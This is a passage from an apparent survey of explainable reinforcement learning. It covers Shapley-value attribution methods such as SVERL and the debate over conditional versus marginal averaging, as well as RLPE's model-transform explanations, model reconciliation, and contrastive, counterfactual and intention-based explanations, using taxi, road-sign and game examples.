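$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Here $s_C$ stands for the visible features of state $s$, and $p^\pi$ is the steady-state distribution, the share of time the agent spends in each state under policy $\pi$. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, the game uses the policy's average action instead of a probability.

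The outcome game measures the return when the agent has to act on those averaged probabilities:

$$\tilde{v}_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big]$$

The modified policy $\mu$ uses $\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C)$ whenever the agent is in state $s$ and the original policy everywhere else, so any change in return comes from what the agent failed to observe in $s$. If the averages put some probability on an action that is impossible in $s$, the remaining probabilities have to be scaled up to sum to 1.

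The prediction game averages an estimate of the return, $\hat{v}^\pi$, over the matching states:

$$\hat{v}_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{v}^\pi(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

In this game the agent observes everything and acts as usual. Hiding a feature only makes its return harder to estimate.

Beechey and colleagues first use the road-sign example with two imaginary cars to show how much the treatment of hidden features matters. Agent A follows the direction if it is visible and otherwise turns at random. Agent B can use either feature. It turns right if it sees "right" or "10 miles", left if it sees "left" or "2 miles", and at random only if it sees neither feature.

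For Agent B at the first junction, the first feature added raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets $\tfrac12(0.5 + 0) = 0.25$ for the behaviour. Both features get 0 for the outcome, because the return is 8 whichever way the car turns.

At the second junction, a wrong turn lowers the return. Choosing at random there earns an average of $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 4$ points, compared with 9 for turning left. For Agent A, only the direction can raise the return from 4 to 9, so it gets all 5 points of credit. For Agent B, either feature can raise it to 9, so each gets 2.5 points.

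| Junction, target and agent | Both visible | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Credit to direction | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, probability of right, A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First, probability of right, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First, return, A or B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, probability of left, A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
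| Second, probability of left, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second, return, A | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Second, return, B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

SVERL's averaging gives the results for Agent B. The car meets only two signs, so either number on a sign is enough to identify the junction.

For predictions, an observer who sees neither feature would estimate a return of 8.5, halfway between the returns at the two junctions. Seeing either feature of the first sign lowers the estimate to 8, so each feature scores −0.25. At the second junction, each scores +0.25. The distance on the first sign therefore scores 0.25 for the action, 0 for the return and −0.25 for the prediction. All three scores are correct under the same averaging.

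Observing a feature can also lower the return. In another example, an agent on a small grid starts in state 1 or state 2, which share a y-coordinate. Its policy is to go east from state 1 and north from every other state. From state 2 the return is 7. If the agent sees only its y-coordinate there, it cannot rule out being in state 1, so it goes east a third of the time, bumps into the edge and wastes a move. Its return falls to 6.5. If it sees neither coordinate, it goes east one time in seven and the return is 6.83. The Shapley values are about 0.33 for x and −0.17 for y, which fairly reflects how misleading y is on its own.

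Explanations of the three targets differ most clearly in a tiny version of Mastermind, in which the agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. After guessing AA, it learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue gets a large positive score for the next action and for the return, because it narrows down the possible codes. It gets a large negative score for the prediction, because two codes are still possible, whereas a clue of 0 would have left only one.

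### Why attributing a value function does not explain an outcome

Several groups had applied Shapley values to reinforcement learning before SVERL, usually by running a Python package called SHAP on a network. Some ran it on the value function, which estimates how well the agent will do. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, which presents an earlier version of the framework, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argue that the resulting scores do not show which features help the agent do well.

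Their example is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The agent plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw. A draw earns 0 and a loss −1. In the position they examine, the opponent has two marks in a line and will win unless the agent blocks by playing the bottom-centre square. The nine squares are the state features. The two squares with the opponent's marks must matter, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

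Attributing the value function gives all nine squares a score of zero. The agent draws from every state it reaches, so the estimated return is always 0 and no square can change it. In the outcome game, hiding the opponent's two marks changes the agent's move and may make it lose, so the squares with those marks get the highest scores. The zeros correctly explain the prediction, but not how the agent avoids losing.

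The opposite error is to assign a contribution to a feature when observing it doesn't change the agent's return. Beechey and colleagues describe a grid in which going north is always best and the returns from the four states are 8, 8, 9 and 9. Attributing the value of going north to the state's features assigns −0.5 to the y-coordinate in the first state, because learning y lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. But the agent would go north whatever it observed, so observing y contributes nothing to its return.

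In 2023 the three authors concluded that attributions of value functions have no relation to performance or behaviour. By 2025 they were treating prediction as a separate thing to explain, which seems the better view. In one of their examples, the agent rolls two dice and may re-roll either, aiming for a total of at least 10. The prediction scores for a 3 and a 6 are −0.22 and 0.23, and across all 36 rolls a die has a negative score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. A prediction attribution is the right explanation for someone who wants to know what makes a situation look promising.

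Beechey and colleagues also criticise earlier attributions of policies. Some researchers applied SHAP to the number of the chosen action. This makes sense for a steering angle but not for separate actions, because averaging action 0 and action 1 gives 0.5, which is not an action. A 2019 study of traffic signals by Rizzo and colleagues used action probabilities but did not specify the distribution of states over which it averaged. Wäldchen and colleagues trained an agent to play Connect Four with some of the board masked, but limited the number of masked squares to keep the training stable. This leaves out some of the groups of features in the Shapley formula, which matters because a feature's importance may show only when many others are missing.

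### What the axioms leave open

The SVERL paper describes its attributions as mathematically justified and uniquely determined by the axioms. This is true once the game is defined. But Agents A and B get different attributions at the same junction under the same axioms, because they differ in what the car does when a feature is missing, which the axioms don't specify.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, made this objection about machine learning models in general. They consider the uniqueness result meaningless because the game can be set up in many ways that give very different results. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues more precisely that the axioms govern how to add up contributions, and that no way of adding them up can repair a badly chosen characteristic function.

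Linearity is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Beechey and colleagues present it as a property of an agent that follows one policy some of the time and another the rest. Such an agent visits a different mix of states from either policy alone, so under their averaging its game is generally not the weighted sum of the two separate games. Its attributions therefore need not be the weighted sum of the two policies' attributions.

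The main dispute is between two ways of averaging. Conditional averaging, which SVERL uses, fills in the hidden features with values that occur together with the visible ones. Marginal averaging draws the hidden values without regard to the visible ones:

$$\text{conditional: } \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big] \qquad\quad \text{marginal: } \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(s_C, S_{\bar{C}}, a)\big]$$

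In the road sign example, Beechey and colleagues describe the car as following the direction on the signs and not using the distance. Conditional averaging still gives the distance 0.25 for the right turn, because "10 miles" only appears on signs that point right. Marginal averaging gives direction 0.5 and distance 0, as for Agent A. This is because the car always turns right if it sees "right" and a distance drawn at random, but turns right only half the time if it sees "10 miles" and a direction drawn at random.

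A second car that goes by the distance and ignores the arrow would take the same route. Conditional averaging would give it the same scores as the first car, 0.25 and 0.25, while marginal averaging would give all the credit to distance. Conditional averaging depends only on what a policy does in the states it visits, so it cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in other states. A misprinted sign reading "right, 2 miles" would send the two cars in opposite directions, so testing them on altered signs would reveal the difference.

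Beechey and colleagues know that conditional averaging can credit unused features, and they offer several arguments in its defence. One is a theorem. Among all policies that can use only the visible features, the conditional average $\mu$ is the closest to the original in mean squared error. For any rival $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi - g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi - \mu)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu - g)^2\big]$$

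The first term on the right does not depend on $g$, and the second is zero only when $g = \mu$. The theorem is correct, but it identifies which imitator with partial information best matches the agent. It does not show that the agent itself would behave like that imitator if a sensor failed.

A more persuasive argument against marginal averaging is that it creates impossible states. In the road-sign example, it needs the car's response to "right, 2 miles" and "left, 10 miles", which the car never encounters. In Minesweeper, it would combine numbers that contradict each other. Beechey and colleagues call the results uninterpretable because they depend on querying a policy in undefined states. A neural network returns an action for any input of the right shape, but it was not trained to act sensibly in these states, so the scores may reflect arbitrary actions.

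They also argue that marginal averaging's main advantage, giving unused features a score of zero, matters little in practice because networks tend to use every feature to some degree. This argument seems weak, because the problem in the road sign example is the size of the score given to distance. Even if the car gave distance a tiny weight, distance would still receive half the credit.

Other ways to handle missing features also have problems. Training a new agent on each subset of features would explain the new agents, which solve a different task, and not the original. Replacing a hidden feature with a placeholder works only if the agent learned during training what the placeholder means. Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces hidden features with values from one fixed reference input. This method has its own uniqueness theorem, but someone still has to choose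 the reference input.

There is no settled convention. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version has become standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal version the most common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, traces much of the disagreement in the field to this choice. In reinforcement learning, *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers both versions.

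Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, takes the opposite position to SVERL, calling the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. They found that a different approach worked better in each of their two cases, credit risk and biological discovery.

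Chen and colleagues' position fits the two cars best. An engineer worried about misprinted signs needs to know what the policy responds to, which conditional averaging cannot show. Someone who wants to know which observations are informative about the car's next turn, on the roads it actually uses, can rely on conditional averaging. Anyone commissioning a Shapley attribution should therefore specify both the target and how to treat hidden features. Beechey and colleagues accept that the user may make this choice, and their games work with either kind of averaging.

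### Reading the scores in Minesweeper

The largest example with exactly computed SVERL scores is Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board with two hidden mines. The 16 squares are the features, and there are about 175,000 states. In the two successive positions examined, several opened squares reveal where one mine is, but only the square at (4, 2) determines the position of the other. That square would be hard to pick out by watching the agent play, but it gets the highest score for both behaviour and outcome.

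Unopened squares that hide mines get negative outcome scores. This may be because observing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it. Beechey and colleagues tested this by computing how much each unopened square contributes to the probability that the agent opens it, and found positive contributions. This supports the explanation, but the test relies on the same type of score. They warn that Shapley values reveal neither causal mechanisms nor the agent's internal reasoning.

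An error in their own work shows how easily people find reasons for a set of scores. In 2023 they reported that a taxi's y-coordinate contributed more to its return than its x-coordinate, reasoning that an agent that knew x but not y might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. Two years later they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two scores. They maintain that the explanation was not entirely incorrect, but it considered only some of the groups of features in the Shapley formula. If the inventors of a method can explain swapped scores, a user's sense that an attribution is reasonable is poor evidence that it is correct.

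### Questions about more than one state

Each of these scores applies to a single state. For behaviour and predictions, averaging the scores over the agent's experience can't show which features matter overall, because the average is always zero. The scores measure departures from an average over that same experience, so they cancel out. For example, direction's score for turning right is +0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second.

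Outcome scores do not cancel in this way. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues also defined a global version, which hides a feature in every state at once and measures how much return the agent loses. In the small grid where y was misleading in state 2, the global scores were 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y, so the y-coordinate is useful to the agent overall.

Neither version covers a habit that shows up only over many runs. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music service that answers 10% of all requests with the same song. Each choice of the song may be fine, so no single action needs explaining. They define a behaviour as any function $m(\pi)$ that turns a policy into a number, such as the average probability of not slowing down when close to the car in front. They suggest replacing the return in SVERL's outcome game with this number, but have not implemented the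 idea.

The expected return also hides risk. Two actions can have the same expected return even though one is safe and the other a gamble. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, therefore attribute the variance of the return, which they split into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid o_C, a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(Q^\pi(O,a) \mid o_C\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid O, a) \mid o_C\big]$$

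Here $O$ is the full observation and $o_C$ is its visible part. The first term on the right is uncertainty due to the hidden features, and it vanishes once the agent observes everything. The second is randomness that remains even then, such as the randomness from an opponent who moves at random. A feature scores well if observing it reduces the uncertainty.

### The cost of exact answers

The Shapley formula uses a payoff for every subset of features, and calculating each payoff may require averaging over all states. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so a single explanation on the Minesweeper board can involve around 11 billion terms. Rachum and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features.

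*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the exact calculation with neural networks. One network learns the characteristic function from states with some features masked, and another learns to output the Shapley values directly. Outcomes are the hardest to explain this way, because every combination of a state and a subset of features defines a separate modified policy to evaluate. A single value network evaluates all of these policies by taking the state and the subset as extra inputs.

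In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact answers are available, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all the networks tested on outcomes. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to an error of 0.1, so whether it is small depends on the size of the scores. Errors also accumulated when one network learned from another's output. Replacing the characteristic network with single sampled states avoided this accumulation and halved the training time.

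Beechey and Şimşek then trained the behaviour networks on versions of the game with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training converged reliably and took no longer as the game grew, but nobody can compute the exact values for these larger versions. A low training loss for the second network shows only that it agrees with the first. The scores made sense in one position, where recent guesses mattered and unused rows did not, but this is weak evidence given the taxi example. They ran no user studies, which they say are essential.

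Farhadyar and colleagues ran a stricter check, using games small enough to compute attributions exactly. They attributed expected return to the squares of the board, which corresponds to SVERL's prediction game, and compared each method's ranking of the squares with the exact ranking. A separate network trained on masked inputs, which is also Beechey and Şimşek's basic approach, reached average rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.49 in two versions of tic-tac-toe and 0.66 in 4 × 4 Minesweeper with three mines. Farhadyar and colleagues' own method, which uses one network both to act and to explain, reached 0.67, 0.67 and 0.80 in the same games. It requires training the agent that way from the start, so it cannot explain an existing policy.

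Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself, because the exact scores are based on the states a perfect player would visit, while the methods learned from the experience of imperfect players. Even so, with a correlation of 0.67 on a board of nine squares, an approximate attribution could rank the wrong square first.

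## Explaining the gap between expected and actual behaviour

People often want an explanation because an agent did something they did not expect, and two people who expected different things may need different explanations. An attribution score does not depend on what the person expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore makes the expectation part of the problem it defines, Reinforcement Learning Policy Explanation (RLPE).

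RLPE has three roles. The actor is the agent. The observer expects certain behaviour from the actor, called the anticipated policy. The explainer has a model of the environment and a set of transforms, which are changes it may make to the model. It searches for transforms that would lead the actor to behave as the observer expected, and these transforms are the explanation.

### A taxi that drives away from its passenger

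The running example is a taxi on a grid with walls. Each action has a small penalty, and delivering the passenger earns a large reward. The observer expects the taxi to head for the passenger, but it drives somewhere else first. The explainer lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it. It still makes the detour, so the walls do not explain the difference. The explainer then tries a world in which the taxi can move even without fuel, and the retrained taxi goes straight to the passenger. The taxi had detoured to a fuel station, and the observer may not have known that it needs fuel.

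A made-up example shows why one change works and the other fails. Suppose each action has a reward of −1, a delivery adds 20, and there is no discounting. The taxi starts with fuel for 6 moves. The passenger is 3 moves east of the taxi, and the destination is 6 moves from the passenger, or 4 without the walls. The fuel station is 2 moves west of the taxi, and a full tank is enough for the rest of the trip.

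| World | Moves if it goes to the passenger first | Can it deliver without refuelling? | Best policy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | No | Station first | 4 |
| No walls | 7 | No | Station first | 6 |
| No fuel needed | 9 | Yes | Passenger first | 9 |

The four parts of an RLPE model $\langle M, \mathbb{A}, \tilde{\pi}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$ are the MDP $M$, the actor's learning algorithm $\mathbb{A}$, the anticipated policy $\tilde{\pi}$ and a finite set of transforms $\mathcal{T}$. The learning algorithm turns an MDP into a policy. The anticipated policy need not cover every state. In the example, it covers only the three cells where the observer expects the taxi to drive east.

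A transform may merge or rename states and actions, so comparing policies across two MDPs requires a mapping $\phi$ for states and a mapping $\psi$ for actions. A policy $\pi'$ in the changed MDP satisfies the anticipated policy, written $\pi' \models \tilde{\pi}$, if

$$\pi'(\phi(s)) = \psi(\tilde{\pi}(s)) \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ that } \tilde{\pi} \text{ covers}$$

Removing the need for fuel does not change the names of states or actions, so here the condition only requires the retrained taxi to drive east in all three cells. The definition assumes one action per state, so anyone applying it to a policy with random choices must first pick one action for each state, such as the most probable one.

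Many changes might satisfy the condition, so the explainer looks for the smallest:

$$\min_{T_1, \dots, T_n \in \mathcal{T}} d(M, M') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{A}(M') \models \tilde{\pi}, \qquad M' = T_n(\cdots T_1(M))$$

The distance $d$ can be any measure of how much two MDPs differ. In their experiments, Finkelstein and colleagues counted the individual elements that had changed.

The transforms come from research on planning, which uses them to simplify problems. Precondition relaxation drops a requirement for an action, such as having fuel. Determinization removes chance, for example by keeping only the most likely outcome of each action. If this restores the expected behaviour, the observer may not know that the action can go wrong. Another transform ignores a state feature by merging states that differ only in that feature and taking a weighted average of their rewards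 and transition probabilities. Merging the taxi's fuel levels differs slightly from removing its need for fuel. If the state with an empty tank has a weight of 0.1, each move in the merged model has a 10% chance of failing.

### Searching through altered worlds

The basic method is Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores the MDPs closest to the original first. It starts from the original MDP and adds one transform at a time. At each step it trains the actor in the new MDP and checks whether the resulting policy satisfies the observer's expectation. The first success is the smallest change that works, provided that distances are additive and a further transform never brings the MDP closer to the original.

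This search takes a lot of computation because it can require training an agent for each sequence of changes. Twenty possible changes give 7,240 sequences of up to three different changes, or 1,350 if order doesn't matter and the search skips reorderings. Finkelstein and colleagues trained their agents for 600,000 to a million episodes in each environment, so even 1,350 sequences could take about a billion episodes.

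They propose two ways to speed up the search. One is to start training from the policy learned in the previous MDP and first update the states that the change affects directly. If a wall is removed, for example, the taxi collects new experience in the cells next to it, and the updates spread outwards. The other is to test changes in groups. If removing all the walls makes no difference, the search skips removing them one at a time. Testing in groups can miss the best answer, because changes that work separately may cancel out when combined.

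The tests covered 12 environments, including the taxi, a slippery frozen lake, puzzles such as Sokoban and the Towers of Hanoi, and two tasks with more than one agent. To simulate the observers, a planning program worked out the best policy for an incomplete model of the task, such as a taxi world without the fuel constraint, and this became the anticipated policy. The search could combine up to three transforms.

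The basic search matched the anticipated policies best, but in one puzzle it took more than seven times as long as the version with both speed-ups. The faster version still achieved 84% in its worst single-agent domain, and lost up to 10% in multi-agent tasks.

It is not entirely clear what the 84% measures. The text defines it as the share of states in which the two policies agree, but a caption describes it as the share of cases in which the search found a satisfying policy. Either way, some results fell short of the full match that the definition requires. The measure also does not take into account what each simulated observer had wrong, although the experimenters knew this. A search could therefore score 100% by finding a change unrelated to the observer's mistake.

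### Correcting the observer's model instead

RLPE resembles an older idea from automated planning called model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, objected that planning systems explained their plans in terms of their own model of the task, which they called a "soliloquy". A person with a different model may find a perfectly good plan strange. An explanation should therefore correct the person's model, and every correction must be true of the robot's model. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in the corrected model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, meaning that no other plan costs less:

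$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = \min_{\pi} C(\pi, \widehat{\mathcal{M}})$$

One example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm before carrying a block across the room. "Moving requires a tucked arm" is a complete explanation, but if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will think the robot has left out a step. A monotonic explanation remains complete whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. In this example, the monotonic explanation is "moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking in the arm lowers it".

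Chakraborti and colleagues tested their search on three planning domains with randomly damaged human models. In two domains, one to three corrections out of ten were enough for a complete explanation, while the third needed four or five out of five. The search slowed sharply as the models diverged. In one domain, it took 2 to 19 seconds for three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours for ten.

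Model reconciliation moves the person's model towards the robot's until the actual plan makes sense to the person. RLPE instead moves the model of the environment away from reality until the agent does what the person expected. RLPE is more practical in that it needs only the person's expectation about behaviour, whereas Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the person's whole model.

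The disadvantage is that an RLPE explanation may be incomplete. Suppose the taxi's observer also believes there is a fuel station next to the passenger. RLPE gives the same explanation as before, because the expected route is the same. But after learning that the taxi needs fuel, the observer would still expect it to go to the passenger first and fill up there. A complete explanation would have to include the station's location.

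Model reconciliation had been applied to MDPs before RLPE. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) allow the person to be wrong about transition probabilities, rewards, the discount factor or where the agent starts. They also distinguish explaining a policy from explaining behaviour. A complete policy explanation corrects the person's model so that the whole policy is optimal in it, including what the policy does in very unlikely states. A complete behaviour explanation only has to make the trajectories the person saw reasonably probable under some policy that is optimal in the corrected model.

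Their paper also describes a way to do without the person's model. In its example, a warehouse robot takes fragile boxes to an inspection station, which puzzles a new employee. The researchers showed people such runs along with various facts about the robot, asked which moves seemed odd, and trained a decision tree on the answers from 38 of them. The tree predicted new answers with a cross-validation score of 0.935. It also predicted that a single fact, that fragile boxes need inspection at that station, would be enough to explain this behaviour, since people could work out that the box was fragile. This takes less work than modelling each person, but it assumes that new users know roughly what earlier ones knew. The method also selects whatever makes the behaviour seem reasonable, and Sreedharan and colleagues admit that it would work just as well with lies, so the facts it draws on must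 be true.

Baier and colleagues wrote in their 2026 overview that model reconciliation remains relevant to reinforcement learning, but that very little work has applied it there.

### "Why not?" and "what if?"

The taxi's observer is really asking why it went to the station instead of to the passenger. This question is contrastive, and the alternative is called the foil. The foil matters even when nobody states it. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. Of the 168 questions they collected from people who were shown plans, about 90% were contrastive and concerned particular decisions.

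Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by adding the foil to the planning problem as a constraint. For "why not go to the passenger first?", the planner would have to find the best plan that does so, and the user could compare it with the original. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa et al., 2018) makes a similar comparison for reinforcement learning and describes the consequences in terms the user understands. Saulières found six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative one, mostly by the rewards each obtains.

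A comparison may show that the foil is worse without showing why. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) look for the reason in concepts that the user supplies. In their version of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent jumps over a skull, and a user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The program lists the concepts absent from the state in which walking left fails. It then samples states in which walking left works and removes any concept absent from one of them. Any concept that remains may be a missing precondition, in this case that there must be no skull on the left. If the user suggests attacking the skull, which is possible but has a high cost, the program reports a minimum cost for attacking when a skull is there. RLPE extends this work to random environments, learning agents and changes other than missing preconditions.

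A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the agent to choose the action the user wanted. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* argues that the definition used for classifiers, a small change to the input that changes the output, is too narrow for agents with goals and plans. According to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), the change may be in the agent's state features, goals, objectives, events or expectations. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for the smallest change to the policy that would raise or lower the return to a chosen level.

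RLPE combines the two kinds of explanation by answering a contrastive question with a counterfactual. The table shows how several approaches apply to the taxi.

| What changes | Answer | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Going to the passenger first would leave the taxi stranded after six moves | Van der Waa and colleagues |
| The state | With fuel for nine moves, the taxi would have gone to the passenger first | *STACHE* |
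| The environment, with retraining | If it needed no fuel, the taxi would have learned to go to the passenger first | Finkelstein and colleagues |
| The policy | The smallest change in the taxi's choices that would bring its return to a given level | Deshmukh and colleagues |
| The observer's model | Moving uses fuel, and the taxi has enough for only six moves | Chakraborti and colleagues |

All five answers can be true, but they have different uses. A dispatcher who can refuel the taxi before it sets out needs the answer about the state. Dispatchers can't act on the answer about a world without fuel, but they can learn from it what they overlooked.

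*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to choose a comparison that fits the user's question. It adjusts the agent's actions when the user asks about slightly different behaviour, and writes code for a new policy when the user asks about a different strategy, such as a simple on-off controller. Such methods are still immature. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only to simple settings such as gridworlds and Atari games. This is slightly exaggerated, because *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Amitai and colleagues that compares an agent's actions with alternatives in a highway environment.

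### Any policy can be made to match any other

Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that, for any two policies, some mapping makes one satisfy the other. To prove this, let $\psi$ turn every action into a single action called "act", and let $\phi$ leave the states unchanged. The changed MDP has only one action, so every policy in it chooses "act" everywhere. Then $\pi'(\phi(s)) = \text{act} = \psi(\tilde{\pi}(s))$ in every state, whatever the observer expected. The mapping would therefore count as an explanation even for an observer who expected the taxi to drive in circles.

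Requiring $\psi$ to keep different actions separate would block this trick but not others. For example, a transform could add a reward of 100 for each move along the expected route. The retrained taxi would take that route, and the explanation would be that the original taxi gets no such reward, which is true but useless. Choosing the smallest change helps only if such changes are large under the chosen distance.

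Finkelstein and colleagues reply that the explainer needs suitable transforms to start with. This is reasonable, but much of the explanation's quality then depends on whoever lists the transforms. That person should write the list before seeing the result and include only real features of the environment that an observer might not know about. The method must also be able to return no explanation. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* example, Sreedharan and colleagues' search can rule out every concept, and it then reports that the user's vocabulary is not sufficient to explain the failure.

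### What retraining leaves unexplained

RLPE's retraining shows what the learning algorithm would produce in another environment, which may not explain why the existing policy acts as it does. Suppose the taxi's state includes both its fuel level and whether it has refuelled on this trip. Every training trip started with a low tank. One taxi learned to go to the station when fuel is low, and another learned to go there whenever it has not yet refuelled. They take the same route, and both go straight to the passenger after retraining in a world without fuel. RLPE therefore gives the same explanation for both, but only the first taxi would skip the station if it started with a full tank.

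Training is also partly random. If retraining in the original environment sometimes produces the expected route, a success in a changed environment may not be due to the change. Anyone using RLPE should therefore retrain the agent several times in the original environment as a control. Starting from an earlier policy saves time, but it may make the result depend on the order in which the search tried the changes.

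Starting each taxi with a full tank is an easy way to tell the two apart without retraining. In tasks with discrete states, *STACHE* does this kind of test systematically, using an exact search that needs no surrogate policy.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) also avoids retraining for each question. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Singh and colleagues train a second model that takes the action the user wanted and the state it would have led to, and generates an image of what the world should have looked like beforehand. If someone has moved an object the agent needs, the image may show it in its old place, and the user can put it back. In a trial with 70 people, those who saw such images identified the cause of a failure 65% of the time, compared with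 27% for the others.

However, the reverse model has to learn alongside the agent, so this method cannot explain a policy that was already trained without one. The reverse model also learns from the same experience as the agent, so it may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. The image is a prediction too, so someone should check that the policy chooses the wanted action in the state it shows.

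### Whose mistake is it?

The trial by Singh and colleagues at least involved people, whereas Finkelstein and colleagues used planning programs with incomplete models as observers. Real people may have no definite expectation, or may reason badly from a correct model. RLPE also produces a list of transforms, which Finkelstein and colleagues leave for others to translate into ordinary language.

Even with a clear expectation, the transform that works may not be the one the observer needs. Suppose the taxi starts with fuel for seven moves instead of six. It still has to refuel, but without the walls it could deliver the passenger in exactly seven moves. Removing either the walls or the need for fuel would then restore the expected route. If the distance counts each as one change, the search may return the walls, which the observer can already see. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning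 and Decision Making* (2020) notes the same problem in model reconciliation, where several explanations can be equally small and users value them differently.

In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) reject explanations built around the recipient's beliefs. They consider workers handing over unfinished tasks, where the next worker may not be known when the report is due. A model of that person's beliefs would be a guess that nobody can verify, so they build reports from system logs and the outgoing worker's notes, which people can check.

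This criticism applies only partly to RLPE. An observer can state the expected behaviour, and anyone can check whether the retrained agent follows it. The guess comes afterwards, when the explainer concludes that the observer did not know about fuel. If the observer is available, the simplest remedy is to ask what they already know and remove those facts from the set of transforms.

An explanation of the gap may reveal more about what the observer did not know than about how the policy works, and sometimes that is what the observer needs. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes a task in which a person misunderstands what two switches do. No reward function that this person would accept as correct can lead the agent to the outcome they want, so adjusting the rewards cannot replace correcting the misunderstanding.

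The mistake may also be the agent's. If the taxi's fuel gauge is stuck on low while the tank is full, the observer was right to expect the taxi to go straight to the passenger, but RLPE would still report that it needs fuel. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can correct either the user's beliefs or the robot's. The system, tested on a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, uses a language model to find where those beliefs differ, without needing a full model of the user. If the robot refuses a task because it believes that a microwave is closed, the user can reply that it is open, and the system corrects the robot's model.

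## Explaining which future the agent is acting towards

A passenger who asks why a taxi is driving to a fuel station usually wants to know what the detour will make possible afterwards. People also often explain each other's behaviour by its purpose. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. Most explanations of reinforcement learning instead describe what in the current state led to an action.

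An agent's expectations (the future states that its value estimates take into account) are different from its aims (the outcomes that its behaviour serves). A blackjack player who takes another card expects to go bust some of the time, but does not aim to. Some explanations need neither, since an engineer looking for brittle behaviour can work with the conditions under which the action changes. But someone deciding whether to override an action needs to know what the agent expects to happen next, and someone planning to use the agent in a new setting needs to know its aims.

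### One value, two futures

Yau and colleagues argue that nobody can recover an agent's expected future from the values it learns in ordinary training if the task has more than one optimal policy. Their proof is a small example without chance or discounting, in which the agent goes up or down from the start and then up or down again.

| Route | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Up, then up | 2 |
| Up, then down | 1 |
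| Down, then up | 1 |
| Down, then down | 2 |

Both first moves have a Q value of 2, so the start has a value of 2 whether the agent is heading for the top or the bottom. A method that receives only this number must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

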